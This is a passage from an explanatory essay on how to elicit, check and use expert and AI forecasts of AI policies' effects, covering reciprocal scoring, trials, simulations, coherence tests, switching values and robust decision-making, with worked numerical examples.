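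Results for related methods are mixed. In one study, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their judgements of unlikely events as much as scoring them against outcomes did. In a repeated game, players paid for matching reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones, while players paid a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for policy.

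### Thirteen policies against Covid-19

In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures and two were bundles. The teams worked for two weeks, and for the first four days members couldn't see anyone else's forecasts. The table gives examples of the policies and two ways of calculating their effect on deaths in 2020.

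| Policy | What forecasters had to assume | Gap between panel medians | Median of individual reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle | A mask mandate, a stay-at-home order and free masks | 48,800 | 48,000 |
| Stay-at-home order | Everyone except essential workers stays home for three weeks, apart from essential visits | 35,000 | 27,500 |
| Mask mandate | Masks are compulsory in all public spaces, including most sidewalks | 30,000 | 20,750 |
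| Contact tracing | The Census Bureau helps to hire and train a million contact tracers | 18,300 | 8,500 |
| Vaccine prize | The first company to supply an approved vaccine for 50 million Americans wins $20 billion | 15,000 | 0 |

The short-term bundle had the largest estimated effect by either measure. The choice of measure can matter a lot, as it did for the vaccine prize. The panel's median forecast of the death toll was 15,000 lower with the prize, but the median forecaster expected the prize to save nobody in 2020.

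The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). Part of the order follows from logic, since a bundle should save at least as many lives as any measure in it unless one of its measures backfires. But this determines the order of only six of the 78 possible pairs of policies, so most of the agreement came from the forecasters' judgement.

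It is less clear what the teams agreed about, because they could have produced similar rankings even if their members disagreed about when the policies began. Karger and colleagues describe the policies as starting immediately, but they told participants to assume that each was in place for all of 2020. Other details suggested a later start, such as free masks reaching everyone by the end of August. A mask mandate could have prevented deaths in the spring if it began in January, but not if it began in August.

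### Agreement without accuracy

The baseline forecasts offer a partial check because they were about the world that occurred. The panel's median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, or 285,000 in the paper's detailed results, and the actual number was about 379,000. The panel did worse on 2021, when its median was about 110,000 and its 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September.

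An error in the baseline can lead to a bad decision even if it doesn't change the ranking of policies. If a mask mandate would prevent the same share of deaths whatever the total, then preventing 30,000 of 285,000 deaths corresponds to preventing about 40,000 of 379,000. A government that thought the mandate worthwhile only if it saved at least 35,000 lives would have rejected it because the baseline was too low.

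Reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that both teams share. If the other team's median was near 285,000, a forecaster who correctly answered 379,000 would have earned less than one who answered 285,000. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams can converge on a misconception, and that this is a more serious problem for forecasts of policy effects than for questions that eventually have answers.

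Forecasters also noticed that honest forecasts might not be rewarded. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The most common reason was that their own team's median, even if wrong, seemed a good guide to the other team's. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

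Later research on Covid-19 supports parts of the ranking. A study of 114 areas of Europe found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the panel had ranked its ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom. The clearest mismatch is the stay-at-home order, which the panel considered the best single measure but several studies found relatively ineffective. The results differ partly because the panel's order was stricter than many American ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a column about the paper, adds that the scientists measured the extra effect of such orders beyond narrower restrictions, whereas the forecasters were probably estimating the total effect.

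According to the column, a closer match would have proved little, because anyone judging Covid-19 policies would soon find the best-known study and could copy its results. Two teams that did so would agree with each other and with the research only because they had repeated the same study.

#### Who to match, and on what

Choosing superforecasters as the reference panel is harder to justify for AI catastrophes than for Covid-19. They earned their reputation on questions where the probabilities were mostly between 10% and 90%, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that nobody had tested them on very rare events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise with 169 participants, used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found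 that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. That supports using a mixed panel, though it doesn't show that either group can judge the effect of an AI law.

Organisers also need to reward accuracy on the quantity they care about. In the Covid-19 study, payments depended on forecasts of total deaths, not on the reductions. Suppose the other team's median forecasts of an AI risk are 4% without the approval rule and 3% with it. A forecaster who answers 8% and 7% matches the other team's one-point difference exactly but has squared errors of 16 and 16. Another answers 4% both times, which implies that the rule does nothing, but has squared errors of 0 and 1 and so earns far more. Since experts disagree so widely about the level of AI risk, organisers who care about a policy's effect should score the difference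 separately.

### Forecasts that a trial can check

A randomised trial shows what happens both with and without a measure, so it can be used to check how well people forecast the measure's effects. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope compared academics' forecasts with the results of 15 ways of motivating people to do a dull online task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. The economist Nicholas Otis later collected forecasts for seven large trials of policies such as job training and psychotherapy. Individual experts picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, while the average of 30 experts' forecasts was right 86% of the time.

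These results support using a panel's average instead of one adviser's opinion. But the trials covered the kinds of measures that researchers have tested before, and an approval rule for AI models has few precedents.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied are closer to AI risk. The panel's median forecasts implied that the share of novices who completed the core tasks would be 15 percentage points higher in the group with LLMs, but it was 1.4 points lower. If the two groups were about the same size, chance could account for roughly 7.5 points either way, so the forecast is still well outside that range.

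The same trial shows that forecasting levels, such as success rates, is a different skill from forecasting effects. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of success rates, but their medians imply an effect of 10 points, which is closer to the result than the whole panel's 15. A policy-maker who chose advisers by how well they predicted success rates would have ignored the virologists.

Trials can also give people a reason to answer honestly about questions that nobody ends up testing. Lehmann notes that if researchers will check only some answers, people still do best to be honest, provided every answer has a chance of being checked. An AI regulator could ask experts how ten changes to its testing procedure would affect the number of security flaws found, then pick one at random and run a trial of it. Experts wouldn't know which answer would earn them money, so they would have reason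 to work on all ten. This approach works better for inspection methods and staff training than for national laws.

### Worlds that researchers can run twice

Simulations let researchers compare both branches for policies that nobody could test in a trial. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a programme to improve judgements about how events would have turned out had somebody acted differently. As IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains, analysts constantly rely on such judgements when they draw lessons from past failures, but researchers had seldom measured their accuracy. Because nobody can rerun history, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Its summary gives no accuracy figures, so FOCUS is better evidence that such tests are practical than that people do well on them.

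*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI forecasters using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and let it run on. Because they impose the change themselves, the result shows the effect of intervening, with no selection effect.

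A simulation can test whether someone reasons well about the effects of a change, but only within rules that a programmer has written. The computer-controlled players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, whereas AI companies would look for ways around a law. Someone who is bad at forecasting the effects of interventions in a simple game probably deserves less trust on AI policy. Success in the game is weaker evidence, because the skill may not carry over to policy.

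### Scoring the branch that occurs

Organisers can also wait until the decision is made and score only the forecast that applies. If the approval rule passes, they compare the forecast for a world with the rule to what happens, and ignore the forecast for a world without it.

Suppose one expert predicts 30 serious AI-assisted cyberattacks without a proposed rule and 20 with it, while another predicts 30 and 29. The rule passes and 21 attacks follow. The first expert was closer, but the rule may have prevented no attacks, because there might have been 21 without it. Scores from many similar laws in different states would be more informative, especially where close votes decided which laws passed. Otherwise, the scores reward forecasts that include selection effects, as payments in conditional markets do.

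The method works best for frequent outcomes. For catastrophes, it would take far too long to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If each of 100 independent cases carries a 3% risk of catastrophe, there is about a 5% chance that none occurs. Organisers can instead score predictions about the steps by which a law is supposed to work, such as how many models the regulator tests on time and how many dangerous flaws it finds. An expert who is wrong about those steps has probably also misjudged the law's effect on catastrophes.

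Karger and colleagues suggest pairing each long-run question with a reciprocal version, which asks forecasters to predict other people's forecasts. As outcomes arrive, researchers can check whether these predictions become less reliable over longer horizons.

### Coherence tests

Some forecasting errors can be found before any outcome is known, because the probabilities contradict each other. A catastrophe by 2030 can't be more likely than one by 2035, and an attack that kills a million people can't be more likely than one that kills at least 100,000. In the Prolific experiment, Karger and colleagues used a similar check to exclude 72 people whose percentiles were out of order or identical on at least two questions.

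The Covid-19 forecasts pass several tests of this kind. Going by the gap between medians, banning gatherings of more than 10 people would save 23,900 lives, and banning gatherings of more than 50 would save 12,000. The short-term bundle would save more lives than any of its three parts but fewer than their total of 90,000, which makes sense because masks prevent fewer infections when people are already staying at home.

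Another test checks whether a forecaster's overall risk estimate is consistent with their estimates for the worlds with and without a policy. In the warning-incident example, the risk after an incident was 6% with the safety policy and 10% without it, and the government had an 80% chance of adopting the policy. The overall risk after an incident must be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10%, or 6.8%. If a forecaster gives these estimates but puts the overall risk at 12%, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

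Researchers should apply this test to one history at a time, because combining histories can make correct forecasts look inconsistent. Across all histories in the example, the risk was 2.0% if the government imposed the policy, 3.6% if it ruled the policy out and 2.9% overall, with a 24% chance of adoption. Weighting the first two figures by the chances of adoption and non-adoption gives 0.24 × 2.0 + 0.76 × 3.6, or 3.2%. This differs from the overall risk of 2.9% because the government adopts the policy mainly when the danger is high and the policy does the most good.

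Coherence is only a minimum standard. A forecaster who thinks every AI law is useless, and so gives the same risk with and without each one, will pass all these tests. Organisers should use the tests to find answers worth querying, but should not reward people for passing, because forecasters could then adjust their numbers to pass without thinking any harder about the policy.

### AI forecasters

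By 2026 AI systems were forecasting ordinary questions about as well as professionals. In a Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished in a statistical tie with a team of ten professional forecasters. In policy surveys, a human panel can't forecast the risk under all 256 versions of an eight-feature law, but an AI system could at little cost.

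There is much less evidence on whether AI systems can forecast the effects of interventions. Lee and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on two changes to their simulated games, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered games more accurately on average with information about the change than without it. The improvement ranged from 0.013 to 0.062.

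Those gains are small, and another result is less encouraging. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, both a meaningless condition and the real one, the change to a republic. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The model scored 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with the meaningless one and 0.360 with the real one. The content of the real condition clearly affected its forecasts, but it made them worse than constant answers of 50%. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and today's models are much stronger. Still, a system that forecasts well in general may not forecast the effects of a policy well.

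A fuller test would score the model's prediction of how much difference a choice makes. A model can improve its forecast for a republic by learning that republics tend to be richer, yet still be wrong about the effect of switching to a republic. Researchers could run each version of a game many times, average the results to reduce the influence of luck, and compare the difference between the averages with the difference the model predicted.

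Tests on real policies have to avoid giving away the answer. If researchers ask an AI system about an old trial, the results may have been in its training data. The way researchers choose questions can also reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. A "no" could not be confirmed until 2040, so if the traveller can already grade the answer, it must be yes. Trials that have started but not yet reported results are a safer test.

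Reciprocal scoring is a poor way to check AI forecasts. Two teams of copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly, because they have the same training and make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies would only partly solve this, because they learn from much of the same text. It would be better to have an AI search the 256 versions of a law for features that seem to change the risk, and then have a human panel forecast a few of those versions without seeing the AI's numbers. If the panel disagreed with the AI about a feature, researchers would know where a trial or a closer look at the evidence was most worthwhile.

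## Turning policy contrasts into decisions

Suppose a panel's forecasts have passed every available check, and a member of Congress knows how far the approval rule and the audit rule would each lower the risk of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack. The member still can't tell which rule to vote for, because the policy contrasts leave out what each rule costs, what else it would change and whether anyone could carry it out.

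### From a fall in risk to a net benefit

The approval rule lets a government office block a release, while the audit rule only requires companies to hire outside auditors. Suppose that without either rule there is a 4% chance over three years of an attack that causes $500 billion in damage. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | Audit rule | Approval rule with full compliance |
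|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of an attack | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| Value of that fall | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Cost of running the rule and delaying products | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Extra losses from ordinary cybercrime | None | $1 billion |
| Net benefit | $4 billion | $8.5 billion |

Cybercrime losses rise because the approval rule also delays models that companies use to find flaws in their own software. A panel that forecasts only catastrophic attacks would miss this, so researchers should also ask about other risks a policy might increase.

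A member choosing which bill to sponsor has to consider each bill's chance of passing, but a member with the deciding vote doesn't. If the approval rule has a 40% chance of passing and the audit rule has a 90% chance, sponsoring them has an expected value of $3.4 billion and $3.6 billion, respectively. The audit rule is then the better one to sponsor, even though the approval rule would be worth more if it passed.

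HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to comparing policies, tells officials to consider who gains and who loses, the effect on public finances and how much risk ministers will accept, rather than choose on a single summary figure. Officials also discount future harms, counting them for less than present ones. They discount most harms at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 45, but use 1.5% for effects on life and health. At these rates, a death in 2100 counts for about a third of a death today, and property damage in 2100 counts for about a tenth. Discounting therefore has little effect on the weight given to an attack before 2030, but a large effect when the forecast is of catastrophe by 2100.

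### The compliance rate that reverses the ranking

The approval rule's $8.5 billion assumes that every company obeys it. Write c for the share of covered models that companies actually submit for approval, and suppose that the fall in risk is proportional to c while the costs stay the same. The net benefit in billions of dollars is then

12.5c − 4

Forecasters expect nearly every company to obey the audit rule because it can't stop a release, so its net benefit stays at $4 billion. The approval rule's net benefit matches that when 12.5c − 4 = 4, or c = 64%. Below 64% the audit rule is better. Below 32% the approval rule costs more than it saves, so it would be worse than no new law.

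If the panel's median forecast of compliance is 70%, researchers could report that the approval rule is better by $0.75 billion. A more useful report would say:

> The approval rule is the better choice if companies submit more than 64% of covered models. If they submit less than 32%, it is worse than no new law. Half of our forecasters expect compliance between 50% and 85%, and the median forecast is 70%.

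A member who knows the industry well can compare the 64% with their own estimate of compliance. If a large company announces that it will defy the law, the member can reconsider without commissioning another survey.

HM Treasury calls a figure like this a *switching value* and requires officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. In its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary project called Willow needs an initial investment of £2 million and stops being worthwhile if that rises to £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%. By contrast, if equipment costs are 40% higher than expected, the net benefit only falls from £582,000 to £432,000, so an official with time to check one estimate should check the investment.

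Switching values also help with effects that nobody can put a dollar value on. For example, the power to block models might let a future government punish companies that oppose it. At 70% compliance, a member who considers that danger worse than losing $0.75 billion should prefer the audit rule.

The Green Book also requires officials to use the record of errors in earlier appraisals to correct for *optimism bias*, the tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. Almost no such record exists for AI laws. If both rules achieved only four fifths of the forecast fall in risk, the switching value would rise to 70%, which is the panel's median forecast, and the two rules would be equally good.

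### What better information is worth

The same example shows how to calculate the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the member thinks compliance is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The approval rule would bring a net benefit of $7.25 billion at 90% compliance and $2.25 billion at 50%, an average of $4.75 billion. That is more than the audit rule's $4 billion, so a member who has to choose now should vote for approval.

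If a study could reveal the true compliance rate first, the member would choose the approval rule at 90% and the audit rule at 50%. The average benefit would be 0.5 × 7.25 + 0.5 × 4, or about $5.63 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $875 million.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time would be worth $375 million, but one that is right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing for this decision, because the member would vote for the approval rule whatever it found. Even a finding of low compliance would lower the member's estimate only from 70% to 66%, which is still above 64%.

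### Questions that change a risk estimate

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for forecasting questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. A *conditional tree* links such events in chronological order and gives the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

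The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick answers to help pick a shorter list for careful study. They scored each question with the formula

P(c) × D₁ + (1 − P(c)) × D₀

where P(c) is the probability that the event happens. D₁ measures how far the forecaster's estimate of extinction would move if it did, and D₀ how far it would move if it didn't. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Dividing by the highest possible score gives a percentage. A question would score 100% if its answer settled whether extinction will happen, and 0% if its answer changed nothing.

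The superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions about events up to 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. A question about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective scored highest, at 6.34%. The highest-scoring question from the platforms, on whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

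The ninefold difference probably overstates the advantage of interviewing experts. Most of the 13 questions had already done well in the quick round, while the researchers had picked the platform questions for their popularity. Some of the averages also depended heavily on one person's answer. Still, asking experts what would change their minds very likely works better than picking the questions that attract the most traders.

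The score measures how much a risk estimate is expected to move, which McCaslin and colleagues call the value of information. It doesn't account for what anyone would do differently. Suppose a warning event has a 20% chance of happening before the vote on the two rules. If it happens, the risk of an attack rises from 4% to 12%, and if it doesn't, the risk falls to 2%. A question about this event would score 9.6%, higher than any question the superforecasters rated.

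This example assumes that each rule removes the same share of the risk, however large the risk is. With expected compliance of 70%, the approval rule is better if the event happens, but the audit rule is better if it doesn't. Waiting for the answer is worth $0.9 billion, all of it from the reassuring answer, because only that answer changes the member's vote. If the member expected 95% compliance, the approval rule would be better in both cases, so the answer would be worth nothing to the member, even though the question would still score 9.6%.

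A question also has to resolve in time to inform the decision, and few governments will delay a 2027 vote for one that resolves in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their questions to be causes of extinction, so a question about a strict AI law could score well merely because governments pass such laws when the danger is high. They treat question-writing as the start of a longer process in which forecasters later estimate what particular policies would do. To choose questions for a specific vote, researchers should first list the options and then look for events that would change which option is best.

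### Using a risk forecast as a trigger

In June 2026, Abaluck proposed a trigger that would let governments act on risk forecasts before anyone has compared policies. If the forecast risk from a laboratory's plans passed a set threshold, the laboratory would have to pause its most advanced work while people audited it. The laboratory could resume the work once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

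Acting on forecasts is attractive because safeguards can start sooner. Under the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies have adopted, safeguards begin when a model shows a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues that this may be too late, because the ability may appear before anyone measures it.

Because counterfactual forecasts depend so heavily on a regulation's details, Abaluck relies on plain risk forecasts to show that action is needed, though they can't show which action. But under the break-even rule, a high forecast shows only that action might be worthwhile, because every available policy might fail. A low forecast can rule out expensive action, because no policy can remove more risk than there is. If the chance of the $500 billion attack is 0.3%, for example, no policy that costs more than $1.5 billion can pay for itself by preventing it.

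Two invented models show how a trigger based on plain risk could go wrong.

| | Risk if released | Risk if held back | Fall from holding it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Model B | 2% | 0.2% | 1.8 points |

Attackers who can't get Model A can use an equally capable rival model, while Model B has no rival. A 3% threshold would block Model A and allow Model B, although blocking Model B would remove more than three times as much risk. The problem would remain under Abaluck's template, which would count only disasters to which the model contributed, because Model A might contribute to attacks that would have happened without it.

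Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but otherwise leaves the threshold for later analysis. Setting it well requires estimating how much a pause would reduce the risk. If a pause costs $4 billion and removes 80% of the risk of a $500 billion attack, it pays for itself once that risk exceeds 1%. If it removes only 10% of the risk, the threshold should be 8%.

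This weakens Abaluck's reason for setting counterfactual forecasts aside. A law that creates the trigger would have to specify the pause in advance, so forecasters would know most of the details they need. They could estimate its effect for a few typical cases, such as a model with close rivals and a model with none, and the regulator could set a threshold for each. The pause would then allow time to compare longer-lasting measures.

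The proposal also needs a better way to combine risks. Abaluck suggests the headline figure might be the largest of the separate catastrophic risks. Five independent risks of 2% would then produce a headline figure of 2%, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%.

### How forecasts reach officials

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to turn forecasts into advice that a political leader could use. Its forecasters supplied probabilities and reasons on five subjects, including autonomous weapons, a crash in AI investment and biological threats. Entrants picked one and wrote a short brief for a named office-holder, with up to three options and a recommendation. The centre published 29 entries and planned to send the best to officials. The forecasts indicated the size of each problem over the next two years or so, but entrants had to judge for themselves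 what their policy options would achieve.

Percentages may not reach the minister. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the Swift Centre's director recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. He expects a minister's private office to send back a brief containing a raw percentage for being too technical. He would count forecasting as a success if it led to a better-reasoned memo, even one that gave the same advice. A switching value should be more likely than a probability to stay in the brief, since an official can write it as "approval works better only if about two thirds of models go through it".

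Experience can make people less willing to use a forecast. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's literature review for the think tank fp21, describes an experiment in which people with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm. Their forecasts ended up less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has called fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs an unsolved problem. The chief executive gives a grant programme as the clearest public example of forecasts influencing a decision. The institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and this partly inspired a large funder to pay for better ones. However, that forecast was about AI progress rather than the effect of a policy.

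*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that effective altruism donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It points to lives saved by malaria programmes and hens freed from cages, but to no comparable case in which a forecast demonstrably improved a decision. It also argues that if forecasts were so useful, more of the money would have gone to forecasting teams working on important questions instead of to platforms and tools.

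Defenders of forecasting reply that it resembles other public research, whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to trace, and that much of the best evidence is confidential. Some also think it is too early to judge. A commenter involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggests studying large organisations to find out what share of spending goes through teams that use forecasts and how much the forecasts change what those teams do.

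The critic is right that the public evidence is weak, but requiring examples of changed decisions is a little too strict. In the earlier example, a perfect study of compliance was worth $875 million even though half the time it would have confirmed the vote the member already planned, with no visible change in the decision.

Organisers could easily collect better evidence by asking officials to write down a provisional choice before they see a forecast and a final choice afterwards. Giving the forecast to only a random half of the officials would also let organisers separate its effect from that of further reflection. This would show whether forecasts change decisions, but not whether the new decisions are better.

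### Choosing without probabilities

Scientists at the research organisation RAND developed *robust decision-making* for cases where people can't agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts look for a policy that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, instead of the one that does best on average. fp21 describes a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, in which analysts combined 30 uncertain inputs into 1,611 possible futures. A carbon tax was always better than no tax. Subsidies were also worthwhile unless climate damage was small and clean technology spread easily, so the analysts needed probabilities for only these two inputs instead of all 30.

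Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the same principles to AI emergencies in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. They therefore chose AI scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and rated how much different government capabilities would help in each. The pilot covers only 13 of 65 capabilities and relies on the researchers' own ratings.

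Most of the decision rules tested put the capabilities in a similar order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do that in 4% of scenarios, and containing a model already in use could do it in 32%. If a full study confirmed the pattern, a government could begin with the capabilities that most rules favour.

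The same method can be applied to the choice between the audit rule and the approval rule. A common approach is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a strategy's result in a given future and the best available result in that future. The table adds a third strategy, in which the government starts with the audit rule and spends $0.5 billion on a trial of approvals. If the trial shows 90% compliance, the government switches to the approval rule after the first of the three years. Costs and benefits build up evenly over time, and all figures are in billions of dollars.

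| Strategy | Net benefit at 30% compliance | At 50% | At 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rule | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Approval rule | −0.25 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 4.25 |
| Audit rule with a trial | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 |

In hindsight, the trial always does nearly as well as the best strategy, though it is never the best itself, so a government that can't agree on how likely companies are to comply has good reason to choose it.

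The choice of which futures to include can affect a decision much as probabilities would, because leaving a future out amounts to treating it as impossible. If the government has to pick one of the two rules without a trial, the audit rule has the smaller maximum regret. If analysts leave out the future with 30% compliance, the approval rule's maximum regret drops to 1.75 and it becomes the better choice. Counting the scenarios in which a policy helps has a similar drawback, because it gives every scenario the same weight. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American emergency-planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

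Robust decision-making also depends on policy contrasts. Every figure in the regret table requires an estimate of how much a rule would lower the risk at a given level of compliance. A panel can supply these estimates by forecasting the risk separately for each level, and members of Congress who disagree about how well companies will comply can then use the same table.
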